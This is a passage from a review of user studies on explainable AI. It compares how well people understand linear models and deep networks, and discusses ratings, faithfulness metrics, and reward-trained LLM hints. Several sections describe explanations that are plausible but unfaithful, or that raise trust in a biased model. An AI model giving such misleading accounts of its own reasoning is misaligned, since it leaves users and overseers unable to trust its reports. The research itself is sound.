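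COVAR's lead over LIME fits the idea that people benefit when the highlighted words are chosen consistently across texts. Neither set of highlights was based on a linear model's raw weights, so the result isn't evidence that people can use those weights.

### Teachers, estate agents and black boxes

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested people who might plausibly use such models at work. In one study, 168 people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a student would fail the final year. In the other, 168 people from the property business used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, to help tax assessors decide which homes to inspect.

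Each person used two of four systems: a linear regression with its formula, a decision tree with its diagram, a random forest with SHAP charts, and a random forest without them. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so it is a black box in the usual sense but not a deep network. For each system, people predicted the output for one student or house and then named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

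Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the two interpretable models and the two black boxes on either task. On houses, however, people with the linear formula and people with the random forest without SHAP were both significantly worse at predicting the output than people with the tree. The formula contained all the information needed to predict the output exactly, but people still had to apply it to the house in question.

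People did much better with the linear formula than with the tree when they had to name the most important feature. In the housing task, 71 of 84 people with the formula chose the house's grade, as did 75 of 88 with SHAP. People with the tree split their answers among the living area (30), the size above ground (24) and the grade (20). Bell and colleagues noticed that many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions explained which features were important.

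People also found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes. In the school study, 41 of 77 people who used the linear regression scored as confused, compared with 14 of 69 who used the random forest without SHAP. Bell and colleagues conclude that extra information can overload people, and that users can understand what a system does without understanding how it works, as with a television.

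This conclusion warrants caution. The random forest "without explanation" came with a description of which features mattered most, and the screen shaded each feature by its importance. People therefore had a global explanation of the black box, and for the second task the shading practically gave the answer. Teachers could also guess, without learning anything about the model, that a student with a poor first-year grade would fail. No group made predictions without information about a model, so the study can't separate these guesses from understanding. Each person also made only one prediction per system, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

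The accuracy of the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by only about one percentage point on both datasets, which supports Rudin's view that tabular data with meaningful features rarely require a black box. But when Bell and colleagues looked only at the quarter of houses the models ranked highest, which is all the assessors would have time to inspect, 85% of the best black box's positive predictions were right, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model.

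### Which models medical students preferred

Textbook diagrams often place models on a smooth curve from linear regression, the easiest to explain and least accurate, to deep networks, the hardest to explain and most accurate. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) asked medical students whether they agreed. On a scale of 1 to 7, one group of 100 rated explanations from models for predicting heart disease from a table of 13 features, and another group of 101 rated models for detecting tumours in brain scans.

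| Model | Accuracy, heart | Median rating, heart | Accuracy, scans | Median rating, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| SVM | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The students preferred trees to linear regression, so the usual curve incorrectly ranks linear regression as the easiest model to understand. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had similarly found, using four other datasets, that explainability didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose and that the pattern depended on the situation.

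The deep network came last because the students saw no explanation of it. In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues showed 98 students the same brain-scan network with various explanations. Its median rating rose from 2 to 6 when the picture marked the area that had led to the prediction, and rose by the same amount when the network's prediction was shown with similar scans and their predictions. Linear regression had scored 3 on the same kind of scans. Different groups gave these ratings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a network with an explanation clearly shouldn't rank last.

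Two details weaken the result for linear models. The SVM used a curved boundary, so it had no single weight per feature, although the paper discusses it together with linear regression as a model based on coefficients. The linear regression was also right on only 44% of the brain scans, while always answering "no tumour" would have been right on 55%. The researchers deliberately withheld these accuracy figures from the students.

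These are all opinions about explanations, but an earlier experiment by the same group came closer to testing understanding. Herm, Wanner and colleagues (2021), in *I DON'T GET IT, BUT IT SEEMS VALID!*, asked 165 people to recall what they had seen and apply it to new problems. People did better with a model that came with an added explanation than with the plain models.

### Experts and additive models

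Professionals might be expected to get more out of a transparent model. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, studied data scientists who used SHAP and a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM extends a linear model by replacing each fixed weight with a curve:

output = intercept + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

If every curve in a generalized additive model (GAM) is a straight line, it is an ordinary linear model. A GAM could also model hotel bookings that rise with temperature and then fall, and the user could still see each feature's exact contribution on a graph.

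Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed 197 more. Jude (2020), who summarized the paper on a Virginia Tech website, reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. The GAM's graphs show exactly what the model computes, so poor approximation can't explain any excess trust in the GAM. People can trust a bad model too much even when they see an accurate graph of it, much as buyers who could see the price formula stayed too close to its price for the three-bathroom apartment.

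### Why the winners differ

The studies rarely agree on which model is easiest to understand:

| Study | What people saw | Outcome measured | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Full calculations of small trees, logistic regressions and networks | Simulating the model | Trees; no significant difference between the other two |
| Slack and colleagues | The same | Predicting the effect of a change | Trees, then logistic regression |
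| Dinu and colleagues | Linear weights, or SHAP for a black box | Choosing the more accurate model | Ridge weights with 19 features, SHAP with 27 |
| Schmidt and Biessmann | Two explanations of one logistic regression | Speed and task accuracy | COVAR, then LIME |
| Bell and colleagues | Linear formula, tree, or random forest | Predicting the output and naming the top feature | No overall difference |
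| Herm and colleagues | Five models, with the network unexplained | Ratings | Tree-based models |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Slack and colleagues had people do calculations, which favours the model that needs the fewest steps. A tree uses only the branches on one path, a linear model uses every feature once, and a network uses every feature several times. Bell and colleagues asked for a single prediction that people could often guess from common sense, so having the exact formula helped little. Dinu and colleagues asked which model was more accurate, which people can't judge from weights unless they already know which features ought to matter.

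A model's size matters most when people have to calculate its output themselves. Slack and colleagues' linear models had at most five features, and nearly everyone would probably have failed with 500. A summary, such as a bar chart of the top features, shows people about the same amount of information however large the model is. Size is then less of an obstacle, but people depend on how well the summary describes the model.

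The deep network's ranking also depends on what the researchers showed. It came last when medical students saw no explanation, but its rating tripled when they saw the relevant part of the scan. Rankings of model classes therefore partly reflect the displays used. When Slack and colleagues used nearly the same layout for logistic regression and neural networks, they found a modest advantage for the linear model. Dinu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either linear weights or SHAP when they showed both in identical charts.

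None of these experiments repeats the hotel-review comparison on another task by explaining a large deep network to one group and a linear model to another. The model comparisons date from 2019 to 2022, and more recent experiments, such as Rawshan and colleagues' work on wine and mushrooms, have mostly compared different explanations of the same network. The 2025 review notes, citing a survey of user studies, that results are often inconsistent across trust, understanding and task performance, so newer comparisons that each measured only one of these could easily differ on which model did better.

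## What people's ratings of explanations measure

A participant can rate an explanation from 1 to 7 in a few seconds, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 90 minutes per person to test whether participants could predict and edit a model's output. Many studies therefore collect only ratings. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between their participants' ratings and their accuracy, and the 85% who called the SVM tutorial useful were only giving an opinion. How useful such opinions are depends on what people have in mind when they give them.

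### One number, several meanings

Suppose a reader sees the review "Great cast, enjoyable music, boring plot" with "enjoyable" in green and "boring" in red, and rates the explanation 6 out of 7. That 6 could record quite different things:

| What the rating records | What the reader has in mind |
|---|---|
| Liking | The colours are neat and quick to take in |
| Felt understanding | I can see how this works |
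| Agreement | I would have picked those words too |
| Trust | I would let this model sort my reviews |
| Real understanding | Without "enjoyable", the model would call this review negative |

Only the last of these thoughts is a prediction that someone can check against the model, and the reader could rate the explanation 6 without having that thought.

Asking people whether they understand a model isn't enough to show that they do, because the word "understand" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A user who only knows when to press "accept" may sincerely say that they understand the model.

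### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against confusing an explanation's faithfulness to the model with its plausibility to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

A linear classifier whose positive training reviews came mostly from a film festival in Toronto might learn a weight of +3.0 for "Toronto", +1.0 for "charming" and −1.5 for "dull", with no intercept. For the review "Saw it in Toronto. Charming cast, dull plot", the sum would be 3.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 2.5, which gives a 92% probability of being positive. A truthful explanation would highlight "Toronto" in the darkest green, while a false one might leave "Toronto" plain and highlight "charming" in dark green.

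Most raters would probably prefer the false explanation because it matches their own reasons for calling a review positive, while the truthful one looks like a malfunction. But anyone who believes the false explanation will wrongly expect deleting "charming" to change the model's classification. That deletion lowers the sum to 1.5, which still gives an 82% probability that the review is positive. Deleting "Toronto" lowers the sum to −0.5, and the model then classifies the review as negative.

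When a truthful explanation exposes a bad model, people can understandably mark down the explanation for the model's faults. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which trust followed the same pattern. People trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

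Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgment entirely. They argue that people can't tell whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They worry most about cases like that of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In such cases, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome.

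"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that better task accuracy doesn't show that an explanation reflects how the model works. A system could highlight random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the nouns and verbs more convincing, so they would follow the model more often when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, is less prone to this problem because the experimenter can compare each prediction with what the model does.

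This makes ratings a poor way to compare linear and deep models. Suppose a linear model and a network both rely on the word "Toronto", which makes no sense to people as a cue. One group rates the linear model's exact weights, and another rates an explanation of the network from a method that happens to favour sensible words. The linear model will get lower ratings because its explanation is accurate. If only the linear model relies on "Toronto", it will again get lower ratings, this time because it is the worse model, even if people can predict its output more easily. The word "Chicago" was a real example in the hotel reviews, a good cue that made no sense to the people who saw it highlighted.

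The same argument applies to linear models. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and point to attention, which researchers once described that way. The test is easy for a linear model, since one can delete a word and check that the sum changes by the word's weight.

### A study of preference alone

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed 455 online workers two explanations of the same prediction at a time and asked which was better. The workers gave 4,970 answers about networks that classified photographs, tweets, spoken words and heartbeats. They did not have to predict what a network would do.

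For tweets, people chose LIME in 70.4% of the pairs that included it, SHAP in 59.9%, similar training examples in 43.7% and Anchor's rules in 25.8%. For photographs, they chose similar examples 89.6% of the time.

Jeyakumar and colleagues report that the explanations from LIME, the method workers preferred for text, also varied from run to run. Someone who saw only one explanation could not have noticed this. LIME sometimes gave a positive or negative score to words such as "at" and "with".

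Jeyakumar and colleagues describe a real version of the Toronto problem. When a network recognizes an aeroplane, some methods highlight the sky around it because the network relies on the sky, but people would rather see the aeroplane highlighted. The researchers call it ironic that these methods may be less popular because they show what the network uses. They didn't test this, but it fits their rankings for photographs, where all the methods that highlight parts of the image came well behind showing similar examples.

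The researchers caution that the rankings show what appeals to people without training in machine learning and don't make any method superior. The study is sound on those terms, but it can't help compare linear and deep models because every model in it was a deep network. The researchers left out tabular data because engineers usually handle it with linear models or decision trees.

### The preferred explanation and the useful one

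Buçinca and colleagues measured both preference and performance. Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. They also saw the answer of a simulated AI that was right on 75% of the plates. For half of the session, the answer came with four photographs of plates the AI treated as similar, and for the other half, with a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized. The table covers the 65 people who saw these explanations.

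| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted the ingredient list, but were significantly better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. Comparing plates may have made the mistakes easier to spot. In one photograph, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the plates could see the error. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people followed the AI because they found the ingredient lists tiring to check. Ratings of understanding were about the same for both explanations, so they didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the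 same main results.

In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions. Preferences reversed, with 62% now favouring similar plates, though people predicted equally well with either explanation (64%). So a preference can depend on what people are doing when they express it. Preferences also reversed when 11 people did the original decision task while thinking aloud, with 8 of them preferring similar plates.

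Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tests are as untrustworthy as ratings, which would undermine much of the evidence on linear and deep models. But their own prediction test was weak. Participants could see each plate's true fat content, so they could have matched the AI 75% of the time by ignoring the explanations and giving the true answer, yet they scored lower. Predicting a model and catching its errors also require different knowledge, as Chen and colleagues' framework shows, so an explanation may well help with one and not the other. Researchers should therefore test people on the task they will have to do.

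The researchers wrote these explanations for a simulated system, so neither kind came from a linear or deep model. The study is relevant to how to compare the two types of model, but it doesn't show which type's explanations are easier to understand.

### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, after experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated their understanding of 48 everyday things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People were more overconfident about mechanisms than about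 facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP scores. Their model, a random forest with seven features, predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with values that raised the predicted risk in red and values that lowered it in blue. They could call up new requests or invent their own. Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it alone online.

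Participants rated their understanding several times on a numerical scale. A rating of 1 meant they could name the model's features, 4 meant they knew which features mattered more, and 7 meant they also knew the effects of particular values and how features interact.

| When people rated their understanding | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
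| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A researcher who stopped after the second row would report that SHAP significantly improved understanding, but by the end the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of the people on video calls, who spent about 11 minutes on it, but hardly changed the ratings of the people working alone, who spent under 7. People got fewer than 3 of the 8 test questions right, when guessing would have got about 1.9. Taking the test lowered neither group's average rating, so they apparently couldn't tell how badly they were doing until someone showed them.

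Some of the final drop may be an ordinary reaction to a poor mark. The test was also harder than the middle of the scale implies. Six of the eight questions asked participants to choose which 20-percentage-point band a borrower's risk fell in, and someone who knew the order of the features could easily be off by one band. Participants were off by slightly more than one band on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something, but less than they thought.

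Chromik and colleagues give two reasons why SHAP might encourage the illusion of understanding. People remember a few cases and turn them into rules that don't hold elsewhere, and separate scores for each feature don't show how features interact. A linear model has no such interactions, so its weights might produce a smaller illusion. This is a guess, because no participant in the study saw a linear model.

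### Explanations with nothing in them

People may rate an explanation highly even when it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When they had only a few copies to make, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. When they had many, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. Psychologists call such reasons *placebic*.

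In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software in a laboratory study of 30 people who used a nutrition recommender. Placebic explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result means that a high trust rating alone doesn't show that an explanation is good. This is why Dinu and colleagues used their random bar charts as a control.

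Simply adding an explanation also raised ratings in the food experiment. Average trust was 3.56 with either kind of explanation and 3.17 with the AI's answer alone, and self-rated understanding rose from 3.67 to 3.84. People also made slightly better decisions with explanations (74% correct against 68%), so the explanations had some value. But the experiment had no placebo group, so we can't tell how much of the extra trust was justified.

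### Five students rate a nearly linear BERT

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, tried to give BERT some of the advantages of a linear model. They removed the constants that a network normally adds in its layers, and changed each unit's weighted sum to

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how well the input x matches it, from 0 for no match to 1 (or −1) for a perfect match. With B = 1.5, the value used in the main experiments, a cosine of 0.81 multiplies the sum by 0.9, and a cosine of 0.04 multiplies it by 0.2. Poor matches therefore contribute little, and fewer words end up with large scores.

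For any one text, the whole network then reduces to W(x)x, a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text's words. The words' contributions add up exactly to the output, as in a linear model. But W depends on x, so a word's weight can change from one text to the next.

Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 short texts, half from a hate-speech task and half from news. They scored how well they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The B-cos explanations scored higher than those from three established methods on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant.

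That is good evidence that these five people found the B-cos explanations clearer and closer to their own reasoning. We can infer little from it about other readers, since all five had technical training, and nothing about whether the five could have predicted the model's output on another text. The B-cos explanations also described the altered network, while the other three methods described an ordinary BERT, so the students may have preferred either the way the scores were calculated or the words that the altered network had learned to use.

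The agreement scale is the more troublesome of the two because raters can give a low score to an explanation that accurately shows a model's bias. Wang and colleagues found such a bias. In the test data, 49% of the posts containing the word "black" were labelled toxic. The ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, the B-cos version with B = 1.5 to 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 to 74%. A faithful explanation of the last model would often have to highlight "black" as a sign of hate speech, and a decent rater would strongly disagree with it.

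Wang and colleagues define interpretability and faithfulness separately, and note that an explanation can be easy to read without reflecting the model's reasoning. They support their claim of faithfulness with tests other than ratings, such as removing the highlighted words and measuring the change in the output. The ratings show only that some readers found the explanations pleasant to work with, which is useful to know about a method that other tests have shown to be faithful.

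### Where ratings agree with performance

People's ratings of explanations aren't always misleading. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues blacked out all but the most important 5% of photographs and asked people whether the visible part matched a label such as "lighthouse" or "office". Some of the visible parts had been selected by Grad-CAM and XRAI, two methods for explaining an image network. Afterwards, 32 people rated from 1 to 10 how well each part depicted its category. The table compares their ratings with the errors in the harder version of the task.

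| Type of photograph | Grad-CAM rating | XRAI rating | Grad-CAM errors | XRAI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 6.7 | 8.6 | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 7.2 | 4.5 | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Landscapes | 7.0 | 5.7 | 15.0% | 19.4% |

The method with the higher rating had fewer errors every time, although the difference in errors for landscapes could be due to chance. One method had the higher rating and fewer errors for objects, and the other did for indoor scenes.

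The raters were well placed to judge because they had just done the task with the same pictures, could see the correct label on the screen, and were asked a question that was almost the task itself. People who can't recognize an office in a small patch of a picture know that they can't, but it is much harder for them to know whether they could predict what a network will do.

Recognizing the picture is also different from understanding the network. When Müller and colleagues gave the network the same small patches, its top five guesses for an indoor scene never included the right kind of room, whichever method had chosen the patch. Yet people misjudged only 6% of the Grad-CAM patches and rated them 7.2. This shows that a patch can be clear to people even when the network can't identify the scene from it. It doesn't prove that the patches were unfaithful, because heavily blacked-out pictures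 are unlike anything the network had trained on.

Designers may also need to know whether an explanation satisfies users. Only users can report that an explanation is exhausting, and they may ignore one they dislike even if it is faithful to the model. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that attention maps that look senseless can make people distrust a network that performs well. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will attend to an AI's explanations, and want ratings to be used alongside performance measures. A hospital that has already checked its model's explanations would be right to ask patients which version they find clearest.

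However, an explanation's truth should be checked before its plausibility. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people explain things for several purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Plausibility is particularly useful for persuading, and they call its pursuit in AI explanations an ethical issue. A company that picks the most convincing account of a loan refusal before checking that it is true is using the explanation to persuade.

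### Training explanations on what people like

What ratings measure matters more with language models, because developers can train them to write whatever explanations people rate highly. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares training on ratings with training on what people decide. Participants judged whether social-media posts came from a person or an AI. Short hints, such as "Look for em dashes", gave them something to look for but no verdict.

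The researchers trained one version of the language model Qwen 3.6 on 18,891 choices between pairs of hints. For another, they first used 21,263 earlier judgments to build a predictor of how people respond to a post and a hint. They then rewarded the model with

reward = log q

where q is the predicted probability that a person who sees the hint will judge the post correctly. (Small penalties kept the hints short and close to the original model's style.)

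In the final experiment, 1,277 volunteers in seven groups made 14,789 judgments. People with decision-trained hints were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people with preference-trained hints and about 50% for people with no hint. Preference training made the hints more popular, since people chose them over the original ones 62.2% of the time, but it didn't make them much more useful.

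Shu and colleagues looked at AI-written posts for which one hint pointed towards AI and the other towards a human author. People preferred the hint pointing towards AI 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. They chose the longer hint 58.7% of the time when it had over 50 more words. A model trained on such choices learns little about which hints are true.

The groups were uneven, with 325 people for the decision-trained hints and 97 for the preference-trained ones, and not all groups ran at the same time. These differences probably don't explain a gap of nine points. A second task, guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress, gave similar results for decision training (61.7%, against 51.2% for ordinary prompted hints), but it had no preference-trained group. The popularity check is more limited. It compared preference-trained hints only with the originals, so the decision-trained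 hints may have been just as popular.

These results do not show that anyone understood the language model better. The reward depended on whether people would reach the true answer, not on whether a hint matched what led the model to flag a post. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the decision-trained hints pointed towards AI, compared with under 40% for every other kind of hint. Much of the gain may therefore have come from nudging people towards the right answer, as signed highlights probably did with hotel reviews. Like the punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, such hints could be useful but unfaithful to the model.

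### What a rating study needs

To treat ratings as evidence of understanding, researchers need control groups. One group should see the prediction alone, and another should see a placebo in the same format as the real explanation, such as the same number of words highlighted at random. If the placebo averages 5.1 and the real explanation 5.3, people are mostly rating the presence of highlighting. A comparison of linear and deep models should also display both models' explanations in the same way.

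A study that collects ratings also needs a behavioural measure from the same people. After rating an explanation, they should predict the model's output for new inputs with the explanation hidden, or say what a given edit would do. Researchers can then check whether people who rated the explanation 6 do better than those who rated it 3. They can also ask for a second rating after people see their results, as Chromik and colleagues did, which takes a few more seconds.

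Comparing how well people understand the two kinds of model also requires knowing what each model uses. A linear model's weights show this, but there is no agreed equivalent for a large network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Researchers can get around this by training both models to rely on a word they choose. They could add "Toronto" to most of the positive reviews in a training set, train a linear model and a network on it, and delete the word from new reviews to confirm that both models rely on it. Raters would then see a true explanation of each model and a false one that looks sensible. If they prefer the false one both times, their ratings can't be used to determine which model is easier to understand,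 however many people take part.

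## Replacing human judges with metrics and language models

Ratings are weak evidence of understanding, and testing what people can do with an explanation takes time and money. Many researchers therefore leave people out and score explanations with a formula, an approach Doshi-Velez and Kim called functionally-grounded evaluation. Others now give the explanation to a language model and test what the model can predict from it.

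### Three formulas, three winners

Most formulas measure faithfulness in one of two ways. Some delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. But deleting the five strongest words from a review, for example, leaves text unlike the training data, so the output may change just because the text is odd. Other formulas use data in which researchers have planted the feature that determines the right answer, and check whether the explanation highlights it. But a model trained on this data may have learned to get the right answer some other way.

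Formulas of the first kind also disagree with each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known ones:

- *Infidelity* uses the explanation's scores to predict how the output will change when someone alters the input, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* keeps only the top features and measures how far the output falls. Lower is better.
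- *Comprehensiveness* deletes the top features and measures how far the output falls. Higher is better.

In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features, A, B, C and D. Deleting one feature at a time lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The table compares three explanations, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness computed from the top two features of each.

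| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of deleting each item individually, but A and B alone produce a score of only 1. C and D look unimportant when deleted one at a time because either can replace the other, but deleting both lowers the score by 19.

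The three formulas give different explanations the best score because of interactions between features, which deep networks are good at learning. In a linear model, the effects of the features add up, so the list of true contributions would get the best possible result on all three.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three measure different things. A highlighted word can mean that the prediction depends on it, or that it is enough to produce the prediction, and the right formula depends on which meaning the reader needs. They apply this to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values. If a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone, Shapley values assign 2 to each. If missed payments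 add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, a notice with room for two reasons lists those instead. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. The notice would also give an applicant whose credit use was misreported no reason to check it.

### Formulas that reward damage

A metric for judging explanations should at least give a worse score to one that has been deliberately spoiled. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this on 13 datasets. Each explanation had one curve per feature, showing how the feature's value affects the prediction. They spoiled the curves by adding noise or by shuffling the effects within each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong feature values.

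Faithfulness correlation checks whether replacing groups of features with higher scores changes the model's output more. It ranked the intact explanation above the spoiled one 98% of the time. Infidelity handled noise fairly well but ranked the intact explanation above a shuffled one only 35% of the time. Two measures of simplicity, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, got the order right only about a third of the time. Noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated.

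A surrogate for a deep network may give a short explanation because it describes the network incorrectly. Counting a linear model's non-zero weights, the usual measure of its simplicity, avoids this risk because the weights are correct however many there are.

### Do higher scores help people?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues compared scores from faithfulness metrics with what people learned from explanations. They recruited 1,150 online workers for three tasks with image networks. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves by cues unfamiliar to laypeople, and the third had misclassified half of the photographs shown to participants. Participants studied images with the network's answers, usually with highlights from one of six explanation methods, then predicted its answers for new images without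 highlights. A control group studied highlights that marked eye-catching areas and were unrelated to the network.

To measure usefulness, Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people who had seen explanations by the accuracy of people who hadn't. For wolves and huskies, all six methods improved accuracy, by 6% to 34%. For leaves, the improvements ranged from 5% to 13%. For the often misclassified photographs, no method helped, and most groups did slightly worse than people who saw no highlights. The faithfulness formulas didn't predict which methods would help, but measures of how complicated the highlights looked were better at predicting where the methods would fail.

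However, the six methods differed in appearance as well as faithfulness, and the differences in appearance could have hidden a benefit of faithfulness. To isolate that benefit, researchers need explanations that look alike and differ only in how correct they are.

### Explanations that are 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such explanations themselves in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. In their study, 200 people looked at wandering curves, each with 200 points, and predicted whether an AI would put each curve in Class A or Class B. There was no real AI. The researchers had added a peak to every Class A curve and a valley to every Class B curve, in a stretch of 30 points at a random position. The rest of the curve had bumps of a similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find by eye.

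Coloured highlights marked where to look on each curve. They covered exactly the right stretch for one group, but for the other three the researchers shifted them sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. The highlights didn't show whether the stretch held a peak or a valley, so they could stay on the screen during the test without giving the answer away. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

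| Correctness of highlights | Average accuracy | People who named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy changed little between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. Most of the benefit had gone by 70%, although the highlights still covered more of the right stretch than the wrong one.

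The averages don't show how unevenly people did with fully correct highlights. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. With highlights that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15. When highlights were less correct, fewer people seem to have worked out the task at all, rather than everyone doing a little worse.

Some people also predicted the AI well without describing it correctly. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct highlights, 12 named the true pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to respond to a shape they couldn't put into words. Across all four groups, another 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath.

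People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, at between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, nearly all correlations were close to zero. At 55% correctness, where people were barely better than chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Ratings would therefore be least informative to a designer when the explanation is bad and a warning is most needed.

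A linear model's weights are always fully correct, but that doesn't guarantee understanding. In the experiment, more than half of the people with perfect highlights scored below 80% accuracy on a rule with one peak or valley. An approximate explanation of a deep network can be worse, because it may prevent understanding that a correct one would have allowed.

These percentages don't apply directly to real explanation methods, though. A surrogate that agrees with a network on 90% of cases isn't "90% correct" in the sense of this experiment, and real methods make other mistakes besides highlighting slightly to one side. Weights can also be positive or negative, a distinction these highlights lacked. Every group had highlights, so the study can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help.

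### An explanation designed to give the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested how much ideal highlights would help people with experience in machine learning. Their networks detected trains and buses in photographs. In one task, participants decided which of two networks was more likely to be right. One of the networks had learned from mislabelled pictures and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer.

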